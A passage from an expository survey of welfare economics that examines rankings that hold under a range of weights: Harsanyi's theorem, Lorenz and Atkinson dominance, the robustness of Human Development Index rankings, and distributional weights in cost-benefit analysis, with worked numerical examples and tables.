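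Sen objected to Harsanyi's claim that the theorem supports utilitarianism, and called the theorem "primarily a representation theorem". The utilities in the theorem describe choices between lotteries, and nothing in the premises connects them with a separate measure of welfare. Suppose Ana and Ben are each indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Their lottery utilities could then be the square roots of their welfare. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum ranks a state in which both have a welfare of 36 above one in which Ana has 100 and Ben has 0, since 6 + 6 exceeds 10 + 0. But total welfare is only 72 in the first state, compared with 100 in the second.

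Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish this from a related point by John Weymark. Preferences over lotteries only rank them, and expected utility is one convenient way to assign numbers to that ranking. Other numbers, such as the cube of expected utility, preserve the same order, but the social ranking is no longer given by a simple weighted sum of them.

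Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi by starting with a classical utilitarian, who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. The extended ranking then has a utility function that depends only on total welfare and is also a sum of separate functions of each person's welfare. If people's welfare can vary independently enough, only straight-line functions meet both requirements. Each person's lottery utility is therefore their welfare measured with a different unit and zero, and anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, possibly with unequal weights.

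This argument shows that utilitarians cannot accept Harsanyi's premises about risk and also treat lottery utility as something other than welfare. It is less effective against someone who thinks Ana and Ben are cautious about welfare itself. The sum of two square roots does not depend only on total welfare, so the extension that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume does not exist in Ana and Ben's case.

Greaves replies differently, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one definite numerical scale. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to make the idea precise, and the dispute is about words. Greaves is right that, if Harsanyi's premises hold, the ranking of states is the same whatever we call the numbers. But anyone setting a range of weights has to choose a scale. Moving from a welfare of 0 to 25 is as large a gain as moving from 25 to 100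 on the square-root scale, but only a third as large on the original scale. The judgement that Ana's gains matter between half and twice as much as Ben's therefore means something different on each scale.

An observer who distrusts lottery utilities can derive sets of additive functions without them. Miyagishima and Yoshida obtain their sums of transformed welfare by requiring the social ranking to be separable, so that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. The transformations then express different degrees of aversion to inequality, regardless of the risks people would take for themselves.

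## Agreement across families of social welfare functions

An observer may be sure that an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, but unsure how much more. Fixed weights for Ana and Ben cannot express this view, because Ana may be poorer than Ben in one social state and richer in another. The observer can use several social welfare functions, formulas that turn everyone's income into one number for the group, and keep only the rankings they all agree on. Le Breton (1991), in *Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics*, credits Serge-Christophe Kolm with the first results of this kind, in the late 1960s, and Anthony Atkinson with discovering them independently in 1970.

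Most of this work assumes that the same income gives everyone the same welfare. This sets aside whether Ana feels a gain more keenly than Ben does, so the only remaining question is how quickly extra income loses its value.

### Lorenz curves and transfers

Suppose that three people could have any of these distributions of income, in thousands of pounds.

| | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
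| A | 3 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

Transferring 1 from the richest person in A to the middle person produces C. This is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, which moves money from a richer person to a poorer one and narrows the gap between them.

A Lorenz curve shows the share of total income that goes to the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and so on. The poorest third receive 17 per cent of the total in both A and C, while the poorest two thirds receive 44 per cent in A and 50 per cent in C. C's curve is therefore never below A's and sometimes above it, so C Lorenz dominates A.

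Atkinson considered social welfare functions that apply the same increasing, concave function to each person's income and add up the results. Concave means that each extra pound adds no more than the one before. When two income distributions have the same mean, all these functions rank the first at least as high as the second if and only if the first's Lorenz curve is nowhere below the second's. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, call the result surprising because economists had seen the Lorenz curve mainly as a way to describe data.

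The result follows from a theorem that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved in 1934. If one distribution Lorenz dominates another with the same total, a finite series of transfers from richer to poorer turns the second into the first. No such transfer lowers a concave sum, so the sum is at least as high for the first distribution. The same argument works for any function that treats people alike and favours these transfers, even if it is not a sum.

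Le Breton and Trannoy (1987), in *Measures of Inequality As an Aggregation of Individual Preferences about Income Distribution*, prove that when the Lorenz curves of two distributions cross, some ranking that favours transfers puts the first distribution above the second, another does the reverse, and a third ties them. All such rankings therefore agree only when the curves do not cross.

Even the ranking of C above A depends on a value judgement. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, points out that some people would not regard a transfer from the richest person to the next richest as equalizing, because it may leave the top two further from everyone else. The middle person has 2 more than the poorest in A and 3 more in C.

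### Distributions with different totals

Lorenz curves compare shares of income, so they don't reflect its total amount. The generalised Lorenz curve multiplies each share by mean income, which amounts to comparing running totals of income. Anthony Shorrocks gave it this name in 1983.

| | Poorest | Poorest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 18 |

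C is at least as high as A and B in every column, and higher in at least one, so it dominates both. A and B are unranked because A is higher in the first and third columns and B is higher in the second. By Shorrocks's theorem, one distribution generalised Lorenz dominates another exactly when every sum of identical, increasing and concave functions ranks the first at least as high as the second. The two distributions no longer need to have equal means.

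Functions in the family can rank A and B differently. If income above 7 adds nothing, A scores 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 and B scores 2 + 7 + 7 = 16. If the cap is 3, A scores 9 and B scores 8. These capped sums play the same role as the corners of a set of weights. Every increasing, concave function is a mixture of capped functions, or a limit of such mixtures, so checking every cap is enough to check the whole family.

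### Weights by rank

Generalised Lorenz dominance is also the intersection ranking for all weightings that depend on people's positions rather than their identities and never favour a richer person. With three people, the weights of the poorest, middle and richest then satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. By the corner test, it is enough to check (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which give the three running totals from the poorest up.

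The best-known member of this family underlies the Gini index. With three people it uses weights of 3, 2 and 1, which give scores of 29 for A, 28 for B and 30 for C. But the weighting (1, 1, 0), which gives the richest person no weight, puts B above A by 9 to 8.

### Atkinson's formula

An observer who finds the whole family too permissive can restrict it. For incomes x₁ to xₙ, Atkinson proposed a formula with one parameter, ε, for aversion to inequality:

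e = [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)).

When ε is 1, e is the geometric mean. In every case, e is the income that would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Atkinson's index of inequality is 1 − e/μ, where μ is mean income. It is the fraction of total income that the observer would give up to have the rest equally divided.

Atkinson explained ε with a leaky bucket. Suppose one person has twice another's income, and the observer carries £1 from the richer to the poorer but loses some on the way. The transfer is worthwhile at ε = 1 if more than 50p arrives, at ε = 2 if more than 25p arrives, and at ε = 0.2 only if more than 87p arrives. Governments that give extra weight to the poor when they assess public projects can use the same parameter.

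| ε | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.67 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.31 | 4.82 | 5.45 |
| 2 | 4.74 | 3.91 | 4.91 |

A beats B in each row and at every other ε from 0 upwards. Under Atkinson's formula, extra income never abruptly stops having value at 7, so the formula excludes the functions that favoured B.

It does not rank every pair. A fourth distribution, D = (4, 5, 7), has a lower total than A but a better-off poorest person. A ranks higher if ε is below about 1.24, and D ranks higher above that. An observer who admits every ε from 1 to 2 therefore leaves A and D unranked. One who would reject the bucket whenever less than half arrives limits ε to at most 1 and ranks A above D. Creedy notes that Atkinson's ranking of countries changed substantially as ε increased.

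### Other ways to narrow the family

The ratio bound r also works for ranks. The weighted difference between A and B is w₁ − 2w₂ + 2w₃. If no weight exceeds r times another, the case least favourable to A gives the poorest two people a weight of r each and the richest a weight of 1. The difference is then 2 − r, so A ranks at least as high as B whenever r is at most 2.

A subtler restriction concerns where in the distribution a transfer takes place. Suppose that four people have incomes of 2, 4, 8 and 10. The second gives 0.5 to the first, and the third gives 0.5 to the fourth. The first transfer narrows a gap of 2 among the poor, while the second widens an equal gap among the rich. Generalised Lorenz dominance cannot rank the result against the original. Many people would call it an improvement, and Le Breton reports that Foster and Shorrocks turned this judgement into a principle equivalent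 to third-degree stochastic dominance. For welfare functions that are sums, the principle requires the value of extra income to fall more and more slowly as income rises. Every version of Atkinson's formula meets this requirement, which is enough on its own to rank A above B.

*A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions* (Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad, 2014) similarly restricts weights by rank, but in two alternative ways. Upward dominance gives more importance to transfers among the poor, and downward dominance to transfers among the rich. With three people, upward dominance requires the drop from w₁ to w₂ to be at least as large as the drop from w₂ to w₃, which ranks A above B. Downward dominance requires the first drop to be no larger than the second. This still allows the weights (1, 1, 0), which favour B, and (3, 2, 1), which favour A, so it leaves the pair unranked.

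### Households with different needs

The assumption that equal incomes give equal welfare is implausible for a single adult and a family with three children. Statisticians usually divide each household's income by an equivalence scale, a number that reflects the household's size, but the choice of scale can change the ranking.

Atkinson and François Bourguignon showed in 1987 how to compare distributions without an exact scale. The observer only has to order household types by need and assume that, at any given income, an extra pound is worth at least as much to a needier household, and that this advantage does not grow as income rises. The test compares the neediest group's generalised Lorenz curves under the two distributions, then adds the next neediest group and compares the combined curves, and so on until everyone is included. One distribution ranks at least as high as the other if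 its curve is nowhere below the other's at any stage.

Take one family and one single adult, with the family counted as needier.

| Starting incomes | Transfer of 5 | Family alone | Both together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 30, single 40 | To the family | Passes | Passes | Improvement |
| Family 40, single 30 | To the single adult | Fails | Passes | Unranked |
| Family 35, single 35 | To the family | Passes | Fails | Unranked |

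In the second row, the family may need far more than the single adult, so its higher income may not make it better off. In the third, the family may need only slightly more, in which case the transfer creates inequality for little benefit.

The 1987 test requires both populations to have the same mix of household types, which is rarely true between countries or over long periods. Jenkins and Lambert (1993), in *Ranking Income Distributions When Needs Differ*, derived criteria for populations with different mixes, and *International comparisons of income distributions* (2003) extended the sequential test to such populations. Atkinson and Bourguignon had extended dominance to two goods at once in 1982. Le Breton finds the class of utility functions behind that test difficult to interpret, a problem that also affects comparisons across several dimensions of well-being.

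### Deriving the family from axioms

Atkinson assumed that the admissible functions were sums. Miyagishima and Yoshida derive this form from separability, which keeps unaffected people from influencing the ranking, and three other axioms. The Pigou–Dalton principle here applies to transfers of welfare instead of income. Continuity means that if a comparison holds for a series of ever closer approximations, it also holds in the limit. Strong Pareto ranks a state strictly higher if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

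The result is agreement among a set of sums, each of which applies one continuous, increasing and concave function to everyone's welfare. Miyagishima and Yoshida suggest global environmental policy and pandemic responses as cases where people disagree about how averse to inequality these functions should be. The axioms do not fix the size of the set, which may contain a single function, a range of Atkinson's functions, or a much wider class. Strong Pareto excludes a function that gives no value to welfare above 7, but not one that gives it a hundredth of its usual value. The axioms alone would therefore not rank A above B if the numbers were welfare levels.

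Separability also distinguishes these sums from rules that weight welfare by rank. Suppose that Ana's welfare rises from 10 to 14 and Ben's falls from 30 to 23, while Cara's stays the same. Under the Gini weights of 3, 2 and 1, if Cara has 5, Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, so the change is an improvement because the weighted gain of 8 exceeds the weighted loss of 7. If Cara has 50, their weights are 3 and 2, and the loss of 14 exceeds the gain of 12. Although a single rank-based rule can therefore violate separability, agreement among all such rules satisfies it, because it gives the same ranking as agreement among all concave sums.

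### How many pairs dominance settles

The simplest dominance test, first-order dominance, compares the poorest person in one country with the poorest in another, the second poorest with the second poorest, and so on. It applies the one-to-one matching of the Suppes–Sen ranking to incomes. Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993), in *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty*, found that it ranked more than 50 per cent of the pairs among ten Western countries, and that generalised Lorenz dominance added another 25 per cent. Moore, in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*, found that generalised Lorenz dominance added less in two international data sets, where first-order dominance ranked 75 to 78 per cent of pairs and generalised Lorenz dominance ranked 82 to 84 per cent. Much of the ranking in these studies was therefore possible because some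 countries were richer at every rank, a comparison that requires no view about inequality.

Years within one country are harder to rank. Aaberge and colleagues compared household incomes in the United Kingdom in 14 years between 1994 and 2010, after adjusting for household size and inflation. Generalised Lorenz dominance ranked 45 of the 91 pairs of years, and all but eight of those rankings were statistically significant. Everyone who values higher incomes and favours transfers to the poor must agree that 2007 was better than every earlier year in the data.

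A critic can fairly object that a method that leaves half the pairs unranked is of little use to a government that has to act. Many studies avoid the problem by reporting a single index, usually Gini's, but using one set of weights hides the disagreement. A committee also cannot expect to merge its members' complete rankings of inequality into one. Le Breton and Trannoy prove that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when every member favours transfers to the poor, as long as at least three people share the income. Dominance satisfies Arrow's other conditions because it does not require a complete ranking.

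Narrowing the family produces more rankings, but how many it produces, and which distribution they favour, can depend on whether upward or downward dominance is used. In the British data, third-degree upward dominance ranked hardly any of the remaining pairs, while downward dominance ranked all but one. Aaberge and colleagues also examined Jobs First, a welfare reform in Connecticut that let recipients keep more of their benefits while working but limited how long they could claim. A randomized trial assigned 2,396 people to Jobs First and 4,803 to the existing programme. Generalised Lorenz dominance did not rank the two resulting income distributions. Third-degree downward dominance favoured Jobs First, with a gain in social welfare of about 11 per cent on the associated measure. Ninth-degree upward dominance favoured the existing programme, by about 14 per cent on a different measure. The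 ranking in favour of the existing programme needs much more extreme weights, with a person at the fifth percentile counting for 89 times as much as the median person, compared with 1.9 times for the ranking in favour of Jobs First. That is a reason to find the ranking in favour of Jobs First more persuasive, but its defenders must still explain why transfers among the better-off should matter more than transfers among the poor.

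When two distributions cannot be ranked, the comparison can also help a government identify which income groups to examine. *Posterior Probabilities for Lorenz and Stochastic Dominance of Australian Income Distributions* (2020) found that no later year in its data dominated 2006, with a probability above 0.97 in each comparison. Most Australians had higher incomes in 2017 than in 2006, but the poorest did not. When the comparison left out the bottom and top 4 per cent, the probability that 2017 dominated rose to 0.89. A government using a single index might have seen an overall improvement without learning that the poorest had not shared in it.

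## Rankings of countries under different index weights

Sen also used ranges of weights to combine the different things that make a life go well. Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, quote an example from his *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), in which people propose relative weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 for one good compared with another. Suppose the goods are schooling and health, and a unit of schooling is worth between a fifth and a half of a unit of health. Everyone then agrees that one unit of schooling and two of health are better than two of schooling and one of health. They also agree that six units of schooling make up for losing one unit of health, because they are worth at least 1.2 units of health. They disagree about whether three units of schooling are enough, because those are worth between 0.6 and 1.5 units of health.

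Indices that rank countries also require a choice of weights. The best known, the Human Development Index (HDI), was launched by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in 1990 and gives equal weight to health, education and income. As Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018) explain in *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, UNDP puts the three on a common scale by setting a lower and an upper "goalpost" for life expectancy, years of schooling and the logarithm of national income per head. A country scores 0 at the lower goalpost and 1 at the upper.

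### From people to dimensions

The mathematics of the intersection ranking also applies to country indices. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) treats each dimension of a concept like a person in social choice theory, with its own ranking of the alternatives. A country's scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ replace people's welfare, and its index value is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. If all weightings are admissible, one country ranks at least as high as another only when it scores at least as high in every dimension, as in the Pareto ranking. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) shows that Sen's model of partial comparability has exactly this structure when the weights add up to 1.

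Equal weights for people express the idea that everyone matters equally, but no similar principle requires equal weights for health and income. Publishers of indices usually choose equal weights because they have no accepted basis for any others. A ranking of countries also gives less information about individuals than the Pareto ranking does. A country can lead another in average health, schooling and income even if many of its people are sicker, less educated and poorer than most people in the other country.

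### The mixing test

Foster, McGillivray and Seth start with a set of base weights, in which an analyst has only partial confidence, and mix in a share of any other weights. If w⁰ is the base weighting and m is the share, the admissible weightings are

(1 − m)w⁰ + mw,

where w can be any weighting that adds up to 1. When m is 0, only the base weights are admissible. When m is 1, every weighting is.

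Suppose country x leads country y by A at the base weights. The least favourable choice of w puts all the weight on the dimension in which x trails by most. If x trails by B there, its lead under the mixture is (1 − m)A − mB. The ranking therefore survives as long as

m ≤ A / (A + B).

If x does not trail in any dimension, the ranking survives even when m is 1, and it is fully robust.

For example, suppose the base weights are equal and x leads by 0.10 in health and 0.05 in education but trails by 0.03 in income. Its average lead is 0.04, so the largest m is 0.04/0.07, or about 0.57. At that value, the least favourable weights are 1/7 for health, 1/7 for education and 5/7 for income. The countries then tie, because the two leads and the shortfall each amount to 0.15/7. An analyst who raised only the weight on income would have to make it more than five times as large as each of the other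 two to reverse the ranking.

### Pairs of countries in the Human Development Index

Foster and colleagues applied the test to the HDI for 2004, when it was still an ordinary average of the three scores. Three pairs of countries from the top ten show that the size of a lead is a poor guide to its robustness.

| Comparison | Lead in health | Lead in education | Lead in income | Average lead | Largest m |
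|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.056 | 0.010 | −0.031 | 0.012 | 0.28 |
| Ireland over Canada | −0.037 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.14 |

Australia's lead over Sweden is no larger than Ireland's lead over Canada, but no choice of weights puts Sweden ahead of Australia. By contrast, Canada overtakes Ireland if the weight on health rises from 0.33 to 0.43.

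Across all 177 countries, just under 70 per cent of the pairs were fully robust, and about 92 per cent were robust at m = 0.25, which lets each weight range from 1/4 to 1/2. These figures make the HDI look less arbitrary than its critics suggest, though many of the pairs consist of countries at very different levels of development. In the top ten, only four of the 45 pairs were fully robust and 20 were robust at m = 0.25. None of the nine pairs ranked next to each other in the top ten was robust at m = 0.20, and Japan's lead over the United States held only up to m = 0.007. A small change in the weights could therefore usually reverse a country's reported rise of one place.

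Other indices have far fewer fully robust pairs. An earlier version of the study, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), compared several.

| Index | Dimensions | Fully robust pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HDI, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% |
| HDI, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 2 | 47.4% |
| The same index, less aggregated | 6 | 4.2% |
| The same index, less aggregated still | 10 | 1.5% |
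| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 6.5% |

### Why correlated dimensions help

The robustness of a ranking depends on how often the dimensions agree, not on how many there are, although the table seems to suggest that adding dimensions makes rankings fragile. For example, if UNDP listed education twice and gave each copy half the weight, every comparison would stay as robust as before.

For two dimensions, Kendall's tau (τ) is the share of country pairs that both dimensions put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The pairs on which the two dimensions agree are the fully robust ones, so the fully robust share is (τ + 1)/2. In the two-dimensional version of the environmental index, τ is −0.053, which gives 47.4 per cent. With more dimensions, applying the formula to the two that agree least gives an upper limit on the fully robust share. For the 2004 HDI,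 the lowest τ is 0.55, so at most 78 per cent of pairs could have been fully robust. If ten dimensions were unrelated, one country would lead the other in all ten in only about one pair in 500.

A high share of robust pairs can reflect redundant dimensions rather than a good index. If health, education and income put all countries in the same order, the weights wouldn't matter, but any one dimension would produce the same ranking alone. The weights matter most when the dimensions carry different information. Human and environmental indicators, for example, are likely to conflict because richer countries usually emit and consume more. Comim and Hirai (2022), in *Sustainability and Human Development Indicators*, discuss the limitations of composite indices and propose incomplete rankings for evaluating the two kinds of indicator together.

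Closer agreement between dimensions can also reduce robustness at smaller values of m. Foster and colleagues give an example of four countries with scores of (30, 80), (100, 30), (90, 100) and (80, 120) in two dimensions. Exchanging the second scores of the first two countries gives (30, 30) and (100, 80), so the second country is now ahead of the first in both dimensions. The number of fully robust pairs rises from two to three, but the number that are robust at m = 0.4 falls from four to three. The second country used to be clearly behind the third and fourth on average, and is now close enough that the choice of weights can change how it ranks against them.

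### Later tests

Permanyer (2012), in *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, studies whole rankings instead of single pairs. A group of decision-makers may only partly specify the weights, and the larger the set of weights they allow, the more the resulting rankings can differ. Permanyer defines a distance between rankings and uses it to study how quickly they diverge as the set grows.

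In practice, it is hard to decide what value of m in the mixing test represents a reasonable degree of doubt. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, propose agreeing on a minimum and a maximum weight for each dimension instead. They also object to requiring full robustness, because it allows weightings that put all the weight on one dimension, which defeats the purpose of combining several.

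The two approaches sometimes coincide. With three dimensions and equal base weights, a minimum weight of 1/6 and no separate maximum gives the same set of weights as m = 0.5. Adding a maximum of 1/2 changes the set's shape, and its corners become the six ways of assigning 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the dimensions. The shape of the set can affect whether one country ranks above another under all the allowed weights. Suppose a country leads another by 0.10 in health and trails it by 0.03 in both education and income. It ranks higher under every set of weights the mixing test allows at m = 0.25, where no weight is more than twice another. But it ranks lower with weights of 0.2 on health and 0.4 on each of the others, which also satisfy a ratio bound of 2. The mixing test excludes these weights because 0.2 is below its minimum of 1/4.

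Seth and McGillivray used their approach to test whether 123 countries had improved between 1980 and 2013 under a range of index weights. They let the weights on health and education range from 0.1 to 0.7 and the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.9. From 1980 to 1985, the arithmetic version of the HDI rose in 111 countries, but only 78 of the increases were robust. Only 33 countries had robust increases in all six successive periods, mainly because income often fell while health and education improved.

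Seth and McGillivray consider this a serious problem for using the HDI to assess progress. The problem is a good reason to distrust changes over a few years, but a country fails their six-period standard if it falls short in just one period. Over the whole span from 1980 to 2013, the HDI rose in all 123 countries, and 110 of the increases were robust. The claim that human development improved in most of the world therefore does not depend much on the weights.

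The newest study, *Poset sensitivity analysis reveals post 2020 changes in human development index components* (Martori Adrian and Hirai, 2026), compares countries without choosing weights. It treats the HDI's indicators as defining a partially ordered set, or poset, in which some countries remain unranked, and uses data from 1990 to 2023 to examine how sensitive this structure is to each indicator. Expected years of schooling had the most influence over the whole period, but life expectancy has become more important since 2020, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic and among the most developed countries. The dimension whose weight matters most can therefore change over time even if the weights stay fixed.

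### The geometric mean

In 2010, UNDP replaced the ordinary average in the Human Development Index with a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores. With an ordinary average, a country can offset a loss in one dimension with an equal gain in another, whatever its scores. With the geometric mean, a loss of a given size lowers the index more when the score is already low.

The mixing test still works, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is an ordinary average of logarithms:

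ln(HDI) = (ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃) / 3.

The analyst replaces each score with its logarithm and applies the same formula. Full robustness does not change, since a country that leads in every score also leads in every logarithm. Smaller values of m can change considerably, because the test now depends on proportional differences. In the earlier example, the leads were 0.10 and 0.05 and the shortfall was 0.03. Suppose also that y scores 0.60 in health and education.

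| Income score of y | Income score of x | Largest m, ordinary average | Largest m, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Switching from the ordinary average to the geometric mean has made little difference to the overall share of robust comparisons. Seth and McGillivray found that 36 countries improved robustly in all six periods under the geometric mean, compared with 33 under the ordinary average.

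The order of the current leaders also depends on the weights. In UNDP's (2025) figures for 2023, Iceland came first with 0.972, and Norway and Switzerland shared second place with 0.970. According to *Human development composite indices* (2025), Iceland has more schooling than Norway but lower life expectancy and income. Applying the test to the logarithms of their scores gives a largest m of roughly 0.14, so Iceland and Norway tie if the weight on income rises from 0.33 to about 0.43.

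The same choices arise in indices of newer subjects. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) ranks countries using weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for its three pillars. It includes an audit of the ranking under equal weights and geometric averages. These alternatives noticeably changed the ranks of a few countries, particularly in the middle of the ranking.

### Weights that flatter each country

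Another response to disagreement about weights is the "benefit of the doubt" method, which scores each country with the weights that suit it best. For each country, a linear program finds the weights that give it the highest score, on the condition that no country scores more than 1 with those weights. A government therefore cannot blame a low score on someone else's priorities. A score of 1 means that the country is best, or joint best, under at least one weighting.

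Suppose four countries have the following scores.

| Country | Health | Education | Average | Benefit of the doubt | Benefit of the doubt without Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 1 | – |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1 |
| S | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

S ranks above R because the weighting that gives S its highest score puts no weight on education, where S does very badly. R scores highest when health and education count equally. The method therefore compares the two countries under different weightings, whereas the intersection ranking requires the same weighting for both. Minimum weights would ensure that education counts towards S's score, but they would bring back the disagreement that the method was meant to avoid.

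The last column shows a second problem, rank reversal. If Q drops out of the data, R can put all its weight on education and score 1, which moves it above S even though neither R nor S has changed. *Addressing rank reversal in subgroup dominance benefit of the doubt model* (2026) proposes a version that makes such reversals less likely by comparing countries within subsets, and applies it to the HDI.

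Weights derived from the data can also produce very different rankings from ordinary weights. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compares 16 methods with a simple average, using ten fictitious countries. Thirteen of the methods gave rankings that correlated with the simple average's ranking at 0.88 or more, but the correlation was 0.56 for the technique behind benefit of the doubt. The invented data contain strong trade-offs, so the gap could be smaller for real countries. The review recommends publishing the separate indicators next to any index whose ranking is sensitive to such choices.

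### Scaling as a hidden weight

All of these tests except full robustness depend on how each dimension is scaled. Doubling a dimension's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, just as changing the unit of one person's welfare changes that person's weight. In the example with leads of 0.10 and 0.05 and a shortfall of 0.03, doubling the income scores increases the shortfall to 0.06. The average lead falls to 0.03, and the largest m falls from 0.57 to 0.33. Multiplying the income scores by 5 produces a tie at "equal" weights.

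The HDI's goalposts determine these scales. UNDP's goalposts for life expectancy are 20 and 85 years, so an extra year adds 1/65 to a country's health score. If the lower goalpost were 45, an extra year would add 1/40, and under the ordinary average each year of life would count for over 60 per cent more. Ghislandi and colleagues point out that the goalposts have often changed between versions of the HDI.

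UNDP also ignores national income above $75,000 per head. Norway's is $112,710, and without this limit Norway would rank above Iceland, even though the weight on income would still be a third.

The objection is serious for the finding that 92 per cent of pairs are robust at m = 0.25, because different goalposts would have produced a different figure. It does not affect the finding that 70 per cent are fully robust, because, as Foster and colleagues prove, this share stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of countries within each dimension. Full robustness still depends on how UNDP combines its two education indicators into one score, since a country can lead on the combined score while trailing on one of the indicators.

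### Dimensions on different kinds of scale

Some dimensions have no natural scale to adjust. Hedden and Nebel point out that one dimension of a concept may be cardinal, perhaps with a natural zero, while another is only ordinal. For example, a country's level of democracy may depend on voter turnout, which is a percentage, and on the independence of its judges, which experts may only be able to rank.

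An analyst could reduce turnout to a ranking of countries, but this would discard the difference between a gap of 1 percentage point and one of 40. Alternatively, the analyst could turn the ranking on judicial independence into numerical scores, for instance with a Borda count, which gives each country a point for every country it ranks above. This treats each step in the ranking as equally large, with no evidence that it is.

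A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that there may be no way to rank countries by how democratic they are overall. It assumes that the overall ranking must be complete, depend only on the scores in each dimension, and satisfy the invariance condition that fits each dimension's scale. These requirements and some other plausible conditions cannot all be met when the dimensions have different kinds of scale. Taken at face value, the theorem implies that countries can be more or less democratic in particular respects but not overall.

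Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits aggregation. One might doubt this view because an analyst who switches from measuring life expectancy in years to months can keep the ranking the same by dividing its weight by twelve. The weight on one person's welfare can be adjusted in the same way when its unit changes. Hedden and Nebel do not defend any particular way of combining dimensions, and suspect that no single method suits every concept.

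An incomplete ranking avoids the theorem more directly, because the theorem applies only to complete rankings. A fully robust ranking, like the Pareto ranking, needs only the order of countries within each dimension. An analyst can also apply a range of weights to the dimensions with meaningful units and require that the higher-ranked country do no worse on the ordinal dimensions. A large enough lead in turnout could then make up for a shortfall in another dimension measured as a percentage, but not for less independent judges.

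## Weights for rich and poor in government cost-benefit analysis

Governments face a similar choice of weights when they decide whether to build a road or tighten a regulation. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials express each gain and loss in money, usually with market prices or estimates of what people would pay, and add them up. Before adding, they can multiply each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight, which is larger for poorer groups, but in most analyses they don't.

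### What an unweighted sum assumes

Leaving out the weights gives every pound a weight of 1, which means giving different weights to different people's welfare. Suppose an extra pound does four times as much good for someone on £20,000 a year as for someone on £80,000. Counting the two pounds equally in effect gives the richer person's welfare four times the weight of the poorer person's. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for weights on the grounds that they would make a dollar's worth of benefit represent the same amount of welfare at every income.

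Even an official who thinks that nobody can compare people's welfare needs a further assumption to justify using the unweighted sum, because the sum approves many projects that the Pareto ranking leaves unranked.

Economists usually defend the unweighted sum as a measure of efficiency, because if the gains exceed the losses in money, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But winners seldom do this, and by the sum alone, taking 60 from poor people to give 100 to richer ones would count as an improvement even without compensation. Blomquist, in *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, recommends basing the main estimates on conventional market values and supplementing them with the effects on particular groups. This approach is reasonable if someone then weighs the two kinds of information against each other.

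Governments also weight money by income when they compare generations, as Freeman and Groom (2026) point out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the UK Treasury. Until late 2026, the Treasury discounted future benefits by 3.5 per cent a year. Of this, 2 percentage points reflected the expectation that people would grow richer, so that an extra pound would matter less to them. A government that gives less weight to a pound when it goes to richer people in the future needs a reason not to do the same for richer people today.

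### From incomes to weights

Let u′(y) be the welfare that one more pound brings to a person with income y. The parameter η (eta) measures how fast this falls. If income rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra pound falls by about η per cent. If η is the same at every income, then

u′(y) = k / y^η,

where k is a constant. Officials choose a reference income m, often the national median, and give a pound at that income a weight of 1. The weight at income y is then

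w = u′(y) / u′(m) = (m / y)^η.

The constant cancels, so the weight depends only on η and the ratio of the two incomes. η corresponds to ε in Atkinson's formula. When η is 0, every weight is 1, which gives the unweighted sum.

If η is known only to lie within a range, analysts can compare the weights of people with similar incomes more precisely than those of people with very different incomes. For example, if η is between 1 and 2, a person with half the reference income has a weight between 2 and 4, while a person with a tenth of it has a weight between 10 and 100.

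### One project under a range of values

Suppose a project costs people on median income 100 in total and gives 60 to people on half that income.

| η | Weight at half the median | Weighted gain | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60 | −40 |
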